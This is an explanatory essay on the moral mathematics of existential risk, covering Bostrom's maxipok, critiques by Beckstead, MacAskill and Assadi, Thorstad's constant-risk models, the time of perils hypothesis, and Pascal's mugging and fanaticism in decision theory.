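Ordinary good deeds change *K* only slightly. If the future holds 10^16 lives, saving a billion people adds one part in ten million, about as much as lowering existential risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom suggests that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for its direct benefit. In 2003 he told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he was more guarded, describing maxipok as at best a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe.

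Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule for decisions under uncertainty, under which one chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose that a government can either fund a programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% or spend the money on a public holiday. The worst case under both options is extinction. Under maximin, the government should choose the holiday, because people would at least enjoy it before they died. Under maxipok, it should fund the programme, because that makes survival more likely. Bostrom rejects maximin because some existential risk will always remain, so following the rule would always mean choosing whatever is best if extinction is coming.

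The step from large numbers to maxipok also needs several ethical premises, which Bostrom sets out:

1. A person's life usually has significant positive value.
2. Values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. The date of a life makes no difference to its value.
4. It makes no difference whether the person exists already or will exist only because of choices that people make now.

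Without the fourth premise, about eight billion lives are at stake instead of 10^16, and the reduction of one millionth of a percentage point is worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million. If we give up the third premise instead and discount the future by 1% a year, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years count for no more than 10^11 years of life today, or a billion lives, and the same reduction in risk is worth ten lives. These results would still justify a cheap safety measure, but not putting existential risk ahead of every other good cause.

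Bostrom argues that other moral views also give people reason to prevent extinction. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Another reason is that people may be wrong about what is valuable, and a civilisation that survives can learn more and correct its mistakes. These are good reasons to make existential risk a high priority, but they don't show that it should outweigh all other priorities, because they don't give survival a numerical value that could be multiplied by a probability.

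### When survival is not enough

Even someone who accepts all four premises can reject maxipok, because the derivation assumes that *K* hardly changes. Beckstead (2013) questioned that assumption in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, soon after Bostrom's paper came out. Some events alter what Beckstead calls the world's development trajectory without threatening its survival. For example, the framers of the American constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still shapes policy and is hard to change. If such differences can last, a small improvement in the values or institutions that the far future inherits could also be worth an astronomical number of lives. Preventing extinction would still be the larger gain, but Beckstead pointed out that a problem's size is only a weak reason to work on it unless we have some idea of how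 much progress is possible.

Bostrom replied by email that his concept already covers many such changes, since being permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, people would need "a more complicated calculation". He thought that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

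The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi supplied that calculation thirteen years later. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, compare an action *x* with a baseline *b* in which the time or money simply goes to waste. The gain in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. Maxipok includes only the first.

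Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the world government therefore lowers expected value from 99 to 95, although governments following maxipok would form it.

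The loss is five times the gain whether the figure of 100 stands for 10^16 lives or 10^52, because the size of the future multiplies both terms. Bostrom's estimates show that existential risk outweighs goods that affect only the present, but they cannot show that it outweighs other permanent changes.

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives another illustration. Suppose there is a 20% risk that humanity does not survive, and that a surviving future would on average be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of extinction would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. The ratio depends on the inputs. If humanity had only a 10% chance of survival, each change would gain 9%. Beckstead's warning about the size of a problem also applies here, because nobody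 has a way of making every surviving future ideal.

### Are likely futures all or nothing?

The second term would hardly matter if likely futures were close to either worthless or ideal. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

According to the first, which Bostrom suggested to Beckstead, any reasonably good civilisation will in time discover what is valuable and act on it. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even well-meaning people with vast wealth could devote it to a mistaken ideal.

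The second argument is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy and free people in a healthy natural world may seem nearly as good as any future could be. If so, most civilisations that survive and flourish would be close to the maximum, whatever else they did. But suffering does not seem to have a limit, since a larger hell seems worse than a smaller one. Bad futures could then differ enormously from one another, and even a minute chance of the worst ones could give survival a negative expected value, which would hardly support maxipok.

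The third argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than a typical one, so a future either includes that use or is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they reply that different groups may control different parts of space. If a group that uses its resources ideally controls half of the total, the future has about half of its possible value, however poorly the others use theirs. This is their most convincing point, because it requires no view about the nature of value. They add that anyone who is unsure which theory is right should usually expect a spread of outcomes rather than two sharp peaks.

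Maxipok could still be a good guide if the effects of everything short of catastrophe faded over time, as those of most political arrangements have in the past. MacAskill and Assadi think the coming century could be different, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. Star systems may also be easy to defend, which would make the first division of space permanent. They judge that a lasting lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. No base rate supports this credence, but it doesn't have to be very high for the second term to matter.

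### A rule of thumb or a law

Part of the disagreement is about how much value must be lost before a future counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's class of flawed realisation includes any mature civilisation that can never achieve more than a small part of its potential value. A future stuck at 10% arguably belongs there, and most of the 72% in Forethought's comparison would then count as existential risk. Cotton-Barratt defends a version of this view in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, arguing that most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes may leave less than 10% of the value and so be existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one.

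The world government is less of a problem for maxipok than it first appears. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom warned that global surveillance strong enough to stop every dangerous group could itself lead to permanent repression. If the new government had more than a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny that destroyed most of humanity's potential, maxipok would also rule it out. MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample works only if the damage is moderate and permanent, as they stipulate. A real adviser could not know that a constitution would make the next billion years 5% worse, but could be much more confident that extinction would be permanent.

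The best reply is that maxipok was never meant to be right every time. As Cotton-Barratt argues, a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter claim that, whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single counterexample would refute that claim, but maxipok could have many exceptions and still be a good rule of thumb.

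They propose a broader target: any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, such as who controls advanced AI or what rights digital minds receive. They do not show that people who aimed at this target would do better on average than people who followed maxipok. In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, their summary of the paper, one reader objects that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

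This reply supports maxipok as a default, but it gives no reason to ignore the second term when its effects are fairly clear in advance, as they might be if a government proposed to put an AI system permanently in charge of enforcing its laws. Bostrom allowed for this in his reply to Beckstead, where he wrote that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome to a corresponding degree.

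## Thorstad's recalculation with risk in every century

Bostrom's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10^16, assumes that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries in a row. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, argues that calculations like Bostrom's contain three mistakes, and that correcting them lowers the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad had circulated the argument in 2023 as *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

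For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts most of the assumptions that other critics reject. He adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and ranks actions by expected value. To keep the models simple, he also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how long humanity is likely to last and how many people there will be.

### A danger that returns every century

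Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth a hundred million lives. His calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at some point in the whole billion years. Thorstad thinks this framing is a mistake and looks instead at the risk in each century. If that risk is always *r*, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, *r* has to be below about 1.8 × 10^-6, or one in 540,000. (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10^-6, a small slip.) Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone, around a hundred thousand times higher. A tiny reduction in risk over a billion years can therefore require an enormous reduction in every century, and people alive today have little influence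 over most of those centuries.

Suppose instead that people can lower the risk only in their own century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), a companion paper, analyses this case with a model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and extinction ends all value. Weighting each century's value by the chance that humanity survives that long gives the future an expected value of

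*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century plus a future with the same prospects as before, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

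*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting one century's risk by a given fraction *f* produces the same gain whatever the value of *r*. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. This adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*, or a tenth of the value of a century. With *r* at 2%, the same 10% cut adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future is then worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing the risk completely for one century gains no more than *v*.

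With Bostrom's population of a billion people who each live for 100 years, *v* is a billion lives, and cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 10^8 lives. Multiplying the same two percentage points by Bostrom's 10^16 lives gives 2 × 10^14, two million times as many. The expected number of future lives falls from 10^16 to four billion.

A hundred million lives is still a great many. In a comment on a forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord says that persistently high risk would reduce the benefit of avoiding near-term extinction from "overwhelming" to "large". With today's population of eight billion, the cut would be worth 800 million lives, five times the 160 million expected deaths it would prevent among people now alive. Future generations would still count for more than the present one, but not astronomically more. The tiny reductions in Bostrom's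 examples would lose their importance, since cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth less than one year of one person's life.

The model also implies that a reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the permanent risk is higher, because there is less to save. It is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% in every century, but only 0.05*v* when the risk is 20%. Ord had made much the same point in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The result is odd for people who campaign about existential risk, since they often argue that the risk is very high.

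Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present one, the 10% cut gains 0.5*v* at a risk of 20%. If value grows with the square of *N*, the cut gains 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5*v*. If people could somehow cut the risk by 10% in every century, including this one, but value stayed constant, they would gain only about 0.56*v*.

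### Surviving one danger and dying of another

A project usually reduces one kind of risk, and Thorstad's second charge is that calculations ignore all the others. His example is a well-known 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme saves

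0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^12 years of life,

at a cost of 12.5 cents each.

But humanity could survive an engineered virus and still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries instead of ten thousand. The table gives the cost of saving one year of life, with Thorstad's corrections, for a high and a low estimate of the biological risk.

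| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk, programme works in every century | With 20% total risk, programme works in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. The programme costs less than that in every entry of the second column, but in only one entry across the two columns that allow for other risks. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, the $35,000 figure falls to about $1,800.

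Ord does not think that Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a mistake. A million years is about how long a typical species lasts, and he finds it more contentious to assume that a high risk will continue. The nautilus belongs to a group that has survived for some 500 million years. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, that alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million-year estimate.

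### The largest population and the likely one

Thorstad argues that Bostrom and others should estimate how many people are likely to live on a planet or in a galaxy, which is a question for demographers, rather than how many it could support. The average woman worldwide had over five children in 1965 and now has about 2.3. In 2022 the figure was 1.7 in Brazil, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea, and populations shrink when fertility stays below about two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without any catastrophe.

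That would be a few hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's smallest estimate. Persuading or helping families to have more children might then matter more than preventing extinction. Thorstad concedes that the projections could be wrong. Groups with large families might come to make up more of the population, for instance, though fertility is falling in those groups too.

The problem remains even if humanity settles space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity starts to spread through space in a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars on long-term survival then does more good than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad adds a thousand-year delay for settlers to fill each new planet before they move on to a star five light-years away. They then spread at only one two-hundredth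 of the speed of light, and the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century for the same result.

Ord replies that the population an environment can support is a reasonable rough guide to future population, and probably a better one than extending today's trends for millions of years. He would add permanent population decline as a possibility, but doesn't expect it to change the average much. He seems right about the average, because if there is a 10% chance that the population stays near the maximum, the expected number of lives falls by at most a factor of ten. The demographic argument also has little bearing on minds that run on computers. Thorstad points out that people could program such minds to value expansion, which would make them far more likely than humans to fill the available space.

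### The time of perils

The most important assumption in Thorstad's model is that the risk never falls. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which writers often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The basic calculation stays the same. Let *S* be the expected value of the future, including this century, if humanity survives this century. Cutting the present risk by a fraction *f* always gains

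*f* × *r* × *S*.

With constant risk, *S* is *v*/*r*, so *r* cancels and the product is *fv*. If the risk later falls close to zero, *S* becomes enormous and *r* no longer cancels.

Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% per century from then on. Once the danger has passed, the remaining future is worth 0.9999/0.0001 × *v* = 9,999*v*. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through the next century and reaching that future, so

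*S* = *v* + 0.8 × (*v* + 9,999*v*) = 8,001*v*.

A 10% cut in this century's risk now gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 8,001*v*, or about 160*v*, which is 1,600 times as much as under constant risk. (*High risk, low reward* at one point gives this result for a later risk of 0.1%, but its own table shows that the gain would then be only 16*v*.) Bostrom's much larger figure corresponds to an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which there is no risk after this century until the billion years are up.

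The danger also has to pass quickly. If the 20% risk lasts ten centuries, the same cut gains about 27*v*, and if it lasts fifty, the gain is back to 0.1*v*. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

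AI matters here because it could cause the time of perils and also end it. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want or what is good for them, might detect engineered viruses, keep the peace between states and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, distinguishes state risks, which continue as long as a situation lasts, from transition risks, which people face only once. Nuclear war is a state risk as long as there are nuclear weapons. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk. If humanity survives it, that danger may be over, and a benign superintelligence with a permanent lead over its competitors could suppress the remaining dangers. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and describes this as a subjective judgement.

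If the hypothesis is true for this reason, work on AI safety could both lower the risk in this century and make later centuries more likely to be safe. The formula *f* × *r* × *S* includes only the first benefit because it holds *S* fixed. A programme to prevent pandemics would have the second benefit only by keeping people alive until a safe superintelligence exists.

### Thorstad's doubts

Pessimists mostly think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that future technologies will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why, and he finds three explanations inadequate.

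Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power, though Thorstad complains that they give few details. One form of wisdom would be greater unity, since a united world would consider the safety of all its people. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would make safety at most twenty times as important to their governments. Pessimists need the risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

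Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of growth offers an economic explanation for why risk would first rise and then fall. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He mainly objects that the model attributes risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

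Settling other planets, which some people expect to make humanity safe, would help mainly against natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 for this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A ship could carry a virus to Mars, and a small colony would hardly stop a superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth. Distances of many light-years might offer protection, but humanity would need many thousands of years to spread that far.

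These are good reasons not to take the hypothesis for granted. However, the paper doesn't assess the explanation that matters most for AI, which is that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity. Thorstad mentions this idea in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. His scepticism about arguments that advanced AI would seek power is a reason to doubt the danger from AI, but it doesn't show that AI could not make later centuries safer.

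Even if the risk falls, later generations have to keep it low. Thorstad calculates that if this century's risk is one in ten, a hundred thousand later centuries would have to carry no risk at all for the average to be one in a million per century. Ord agrees that this is a serious difficulty, and has suggested a constitution for humanity under which each generation may use only a shrinking share of a fixed budget of risk.

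In the comments on Thorstad's 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that the time of perils hypothesis is less surprising than he makes it sound. Humanity has survived for a long time, so the risk was presumably low in the past. Anyone who thinks it is 20% today already believes that it has jumped, and it isn't obvious why it should stay high rather than fall back. Another reader replied that the risk could keep rising, or rise and fall repeatedly, and that Thorstad is arguing against a fall that is both fast and very large. The first reader conceded the point but still thought that such general considerations could not justify a credence as low as one in 100,000.

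### How much the answer can vary

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) tested the model on a much wider range of scenarios. The report combines four possible paths for the risk with five for the value of the future, and counts time in years instead of centuries. For twelve of these twenty scenarios, the table shows how much humanity would gain from cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01% of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

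| Path of the risk | Constant value | Value grows linearly | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| Two separate times of perils | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 |

The smallest figure agrees with Thorstad's formula, since 0.01% of five years is 0.0005 years. For eight billion people, even this comes to four million years of life. The largest figure is about 110 million times as great and requires two favourable assumptions, a time of perils and cubic growth. A time of perils alone multiplies the gain by about 18, and cubic growth alone by nearly 700. The combined effect is much larger because cubic growth adds most of its value in the distant future, which humanity is unlikely to reach unless the risk falls. A second dangerous period later on reduces the gain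 by only about a fifth.

The gain also depends on how long the effects of a safety measure last. If the risk stays lower for 50 years instead of five, the gain is about ten times as large in most scenarios. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of many measures would last longer than that, because laws and technologies change and somebody else might have introduced the same measure a few years later. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so comparing them shows how much the gain depends on the assumptions but not which estimate is most plausible.

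### How much credence is enough?

Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects to the way Thorstad uses this conclusion. Chappell points out that an expected value is an average over all the models a person takes seriously, weighted by credence, so a hypothesis that is probably false can still supply nearly all of the average if the stakes are large enough.

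The most favourable case for Bostrom has two centuries at 20% risk and then no risk until the billion years are over. In that case, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 160,000*v*. With a 1% credence in this case and a 99% credence in constant risk, the expected gain is about 1,600*v*. With a 10% credence, it is about 16,000*v*. The two scenarios contribute equally only if the credence in the safe future is about one in 1.6 million. The dispute is therefore about whether the chance of a very long and safe future is more like one in a hundred or less than one in a million, and showing that it is below one half doesn't settle that.

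This reply works only if the risk may later be lower than it is now. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk isn't enough, because cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* whatever that level is. A slow decline isn't enough either. A reader of Chappell's post showed that if the risk in the *N*th century falls roughly in line with 1/*N*, the value of an endless future has no upper limit, but it grows extremely slowly as centuries are added. If the risk is 1/5 in this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after and so on, a billion years are worth only about 58*v*, and a 10% cut now gains about 1.5*v*. The astronomical figures require a much steeper fall in risk, or later centuries that are far more valuable than this one.

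*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, December 2025) puts numbers on the same objection. The pseudonymous blogger supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to about zero and, if it could, only a 10% chance that a humanity saved from one catastrophe would do so before another struck. Together these doubts divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which makes little difference to a number as large as 10^52, Bostrom's largest estimate. The blogger thinks advanced AI gives a realistic chance of reaching such safety, and treats low population growth as another doubt that removes a few more zeros from the estimate.

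Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), published later that month, challenges the credences themselves. The hypothesis needs four things to be true together: the risk is now 10% to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years without exception. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that the chance of all four is anywhere near 1%, or even 10^-15. People can invent any number of stories with enormous stakes, such as his example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that story a probability below 10^-100. He also warns against repeating the reply, because someone who answers a dozen separate objections by saying that each leaves a 1% chance of being right has reduced the estimate by a factor of 10^24, which more than cancels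 Bostrom's 10^16.

The comparison with the carols is unfair. As another reader pointed out under the post, people generally don't want humanity to die out and will probably keep trying to prevent it, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. A lasting aim of this kind is some evidence that the risk will fall, though not that it will fall ten-thousandfold. Thorstad's request for an argument to support the 1% is more reasonable, and Chappell says the figure was only an illustration. But a credence of less than one in a million also needs support, and Thorstad's papers don't provide it, especially since *High risk, low reward* leaves out AI.

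Ord objects to the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which alludes to a chapter by Parfit about common errors in moral arithmetic, such as counting only one's own share of a benefit that a group produces. Thorstad's paper disputes assumptions about future risk and population, not the arithmetic of adding up expected welfare. The objection is fair, and Thorstad's constant risk is as much an assumption as Bostrom's billion years. Ord thinks Bostrom needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will eventually fall to the level of the longest-lived species, and that a safety project doesn't have to cause that fall by itself.

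Ord suggests that critics would do better to accept the estimates as averages and question whether people should base decisions on such averages. In the example with a 1% credence in a safe billion years, more than 99.99% of the expected gain comes from that scenario, which the person making the calculation thinks is 99% likely to be false.

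## Pascal's mugging and the problem of tiny probabilities

Ord's suggestion raises the general question in decision theory of whether people should act on an expected value that comes almost entirely from very unlikely outcomes. Philosophers often discuss this problem through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of its coming true seems to outweigh everything else. The name refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The mugging involves only finite amounts, so the paradoxes of infinity cannot explain the problem.

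### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The number in the threat is far larger still.

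Yudkowsky was thinking about a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat and keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would let such threats override everything else. He had no solution, but he would doubt his own understanding of rationality before he would pay.

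One reader objected that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after taking the money. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. With so many lives at stake, the payment would make a difference unless the two probabilities were exactly equal.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the promise is worth a tenth of a livre. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which would be worth 20 livres at the same odds. Pascal sensibly answers that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100.

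The mugger now claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Only then does the mugger name his price: for the wallet, he will add 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days to Pascal's life. Pascal values 10 livres as much as one happy day, so his expected gain is

10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days.

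Pascal hands over his wallet after agreeing that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, that risk is no reason to refuse a bet with a higher expected value, and that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise is 10^-16 however much he promises.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that refusing to act on a probability as small as 10^-16, however sensible it seems, has implausible consequences. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years for another small reduction in the probability, and so on.

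| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | About 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies her expected years by 9.99, and each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them she almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be fanatical (they say "reckless"), so that a tiny enough chance of a large enough good beats any certain good, and the woman should take every trade. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Or it may be intransitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. A person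 who followed an intransitive theory could pay the devil to swap the last ticket back for the first, and then start trading again.

Fanaticism has problems besides the mugging. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. The gamble is then better than any prize it can yield, and the player would trade whatever she won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatical theories face a puzzle of this kind, even those that reject expected value. Under weak assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

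### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers defend fanaticism, and those who do mostly accept it because it follows from expected value theory. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for it without assuming that theory. Its main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second would fund research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of succeeding, but success might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too.

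He doesn't trust that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. He also presents opponents of fanaticism with a dilemma. If they say that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people beats saving one person for certain, but that no such gamble beats saving a thousand, then their ranking of two options can reverse when the number of lives in each is multiplied by a thousand. If they say instead that no such gamble beats any certain good, however small, then they must accept that, for some pair of almost equal probabilities, a tiny good at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomically large one at the lower.

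Wilkinson also argues that if each additional good life adds less to the value of the world, the right choice today may depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about distant galaxies. It is hard to believe that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because things once went well somewhere else.

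These arguments show that the alternatives are stranger than they look, but they don't solve the St Petersburg puzzle. They also take the probabilities as given. In a real mugging, people are reluctant to pay in good part because they suspect that the 10^-16 is made up, and a person can suspect this without rejecting fanaticism.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Monton (2019) defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Monton argues that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-10^16 bet.

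Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, and that even fanatical choices produce good results if people make enough of them. But if all eight billion people took an independent bet at these odds every day for a century, there would be only about a 3% chance of even one win. The bets would not really be independent either, because everyone loses if the mugger's magic doesn't exist.

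Any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so a careless version of the threshold rule would have us ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but then saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who follow the rule will not care whether a risk they are ignoring becomes much smaller or its harm much worse.

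Some small risks clearly deserve attention. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) recalls a dispute around 2000 about whether a particle collider could create matter that would destroy the Earth. A safety analysis put the chance at no more than 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that this limit still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths. Anyone who ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would have overlooked them.

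A threshold can also block a good plan when many donors share the funding. Suppose that a billion dollars would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and that 10,000 donors could each give $100,000. Each donor's share of the reduction is one in ten million. If all of them ignore probabilities below one in a million, nobody gives. A government with the same rule would still fund the whole programme, because it would consider the full reduction.

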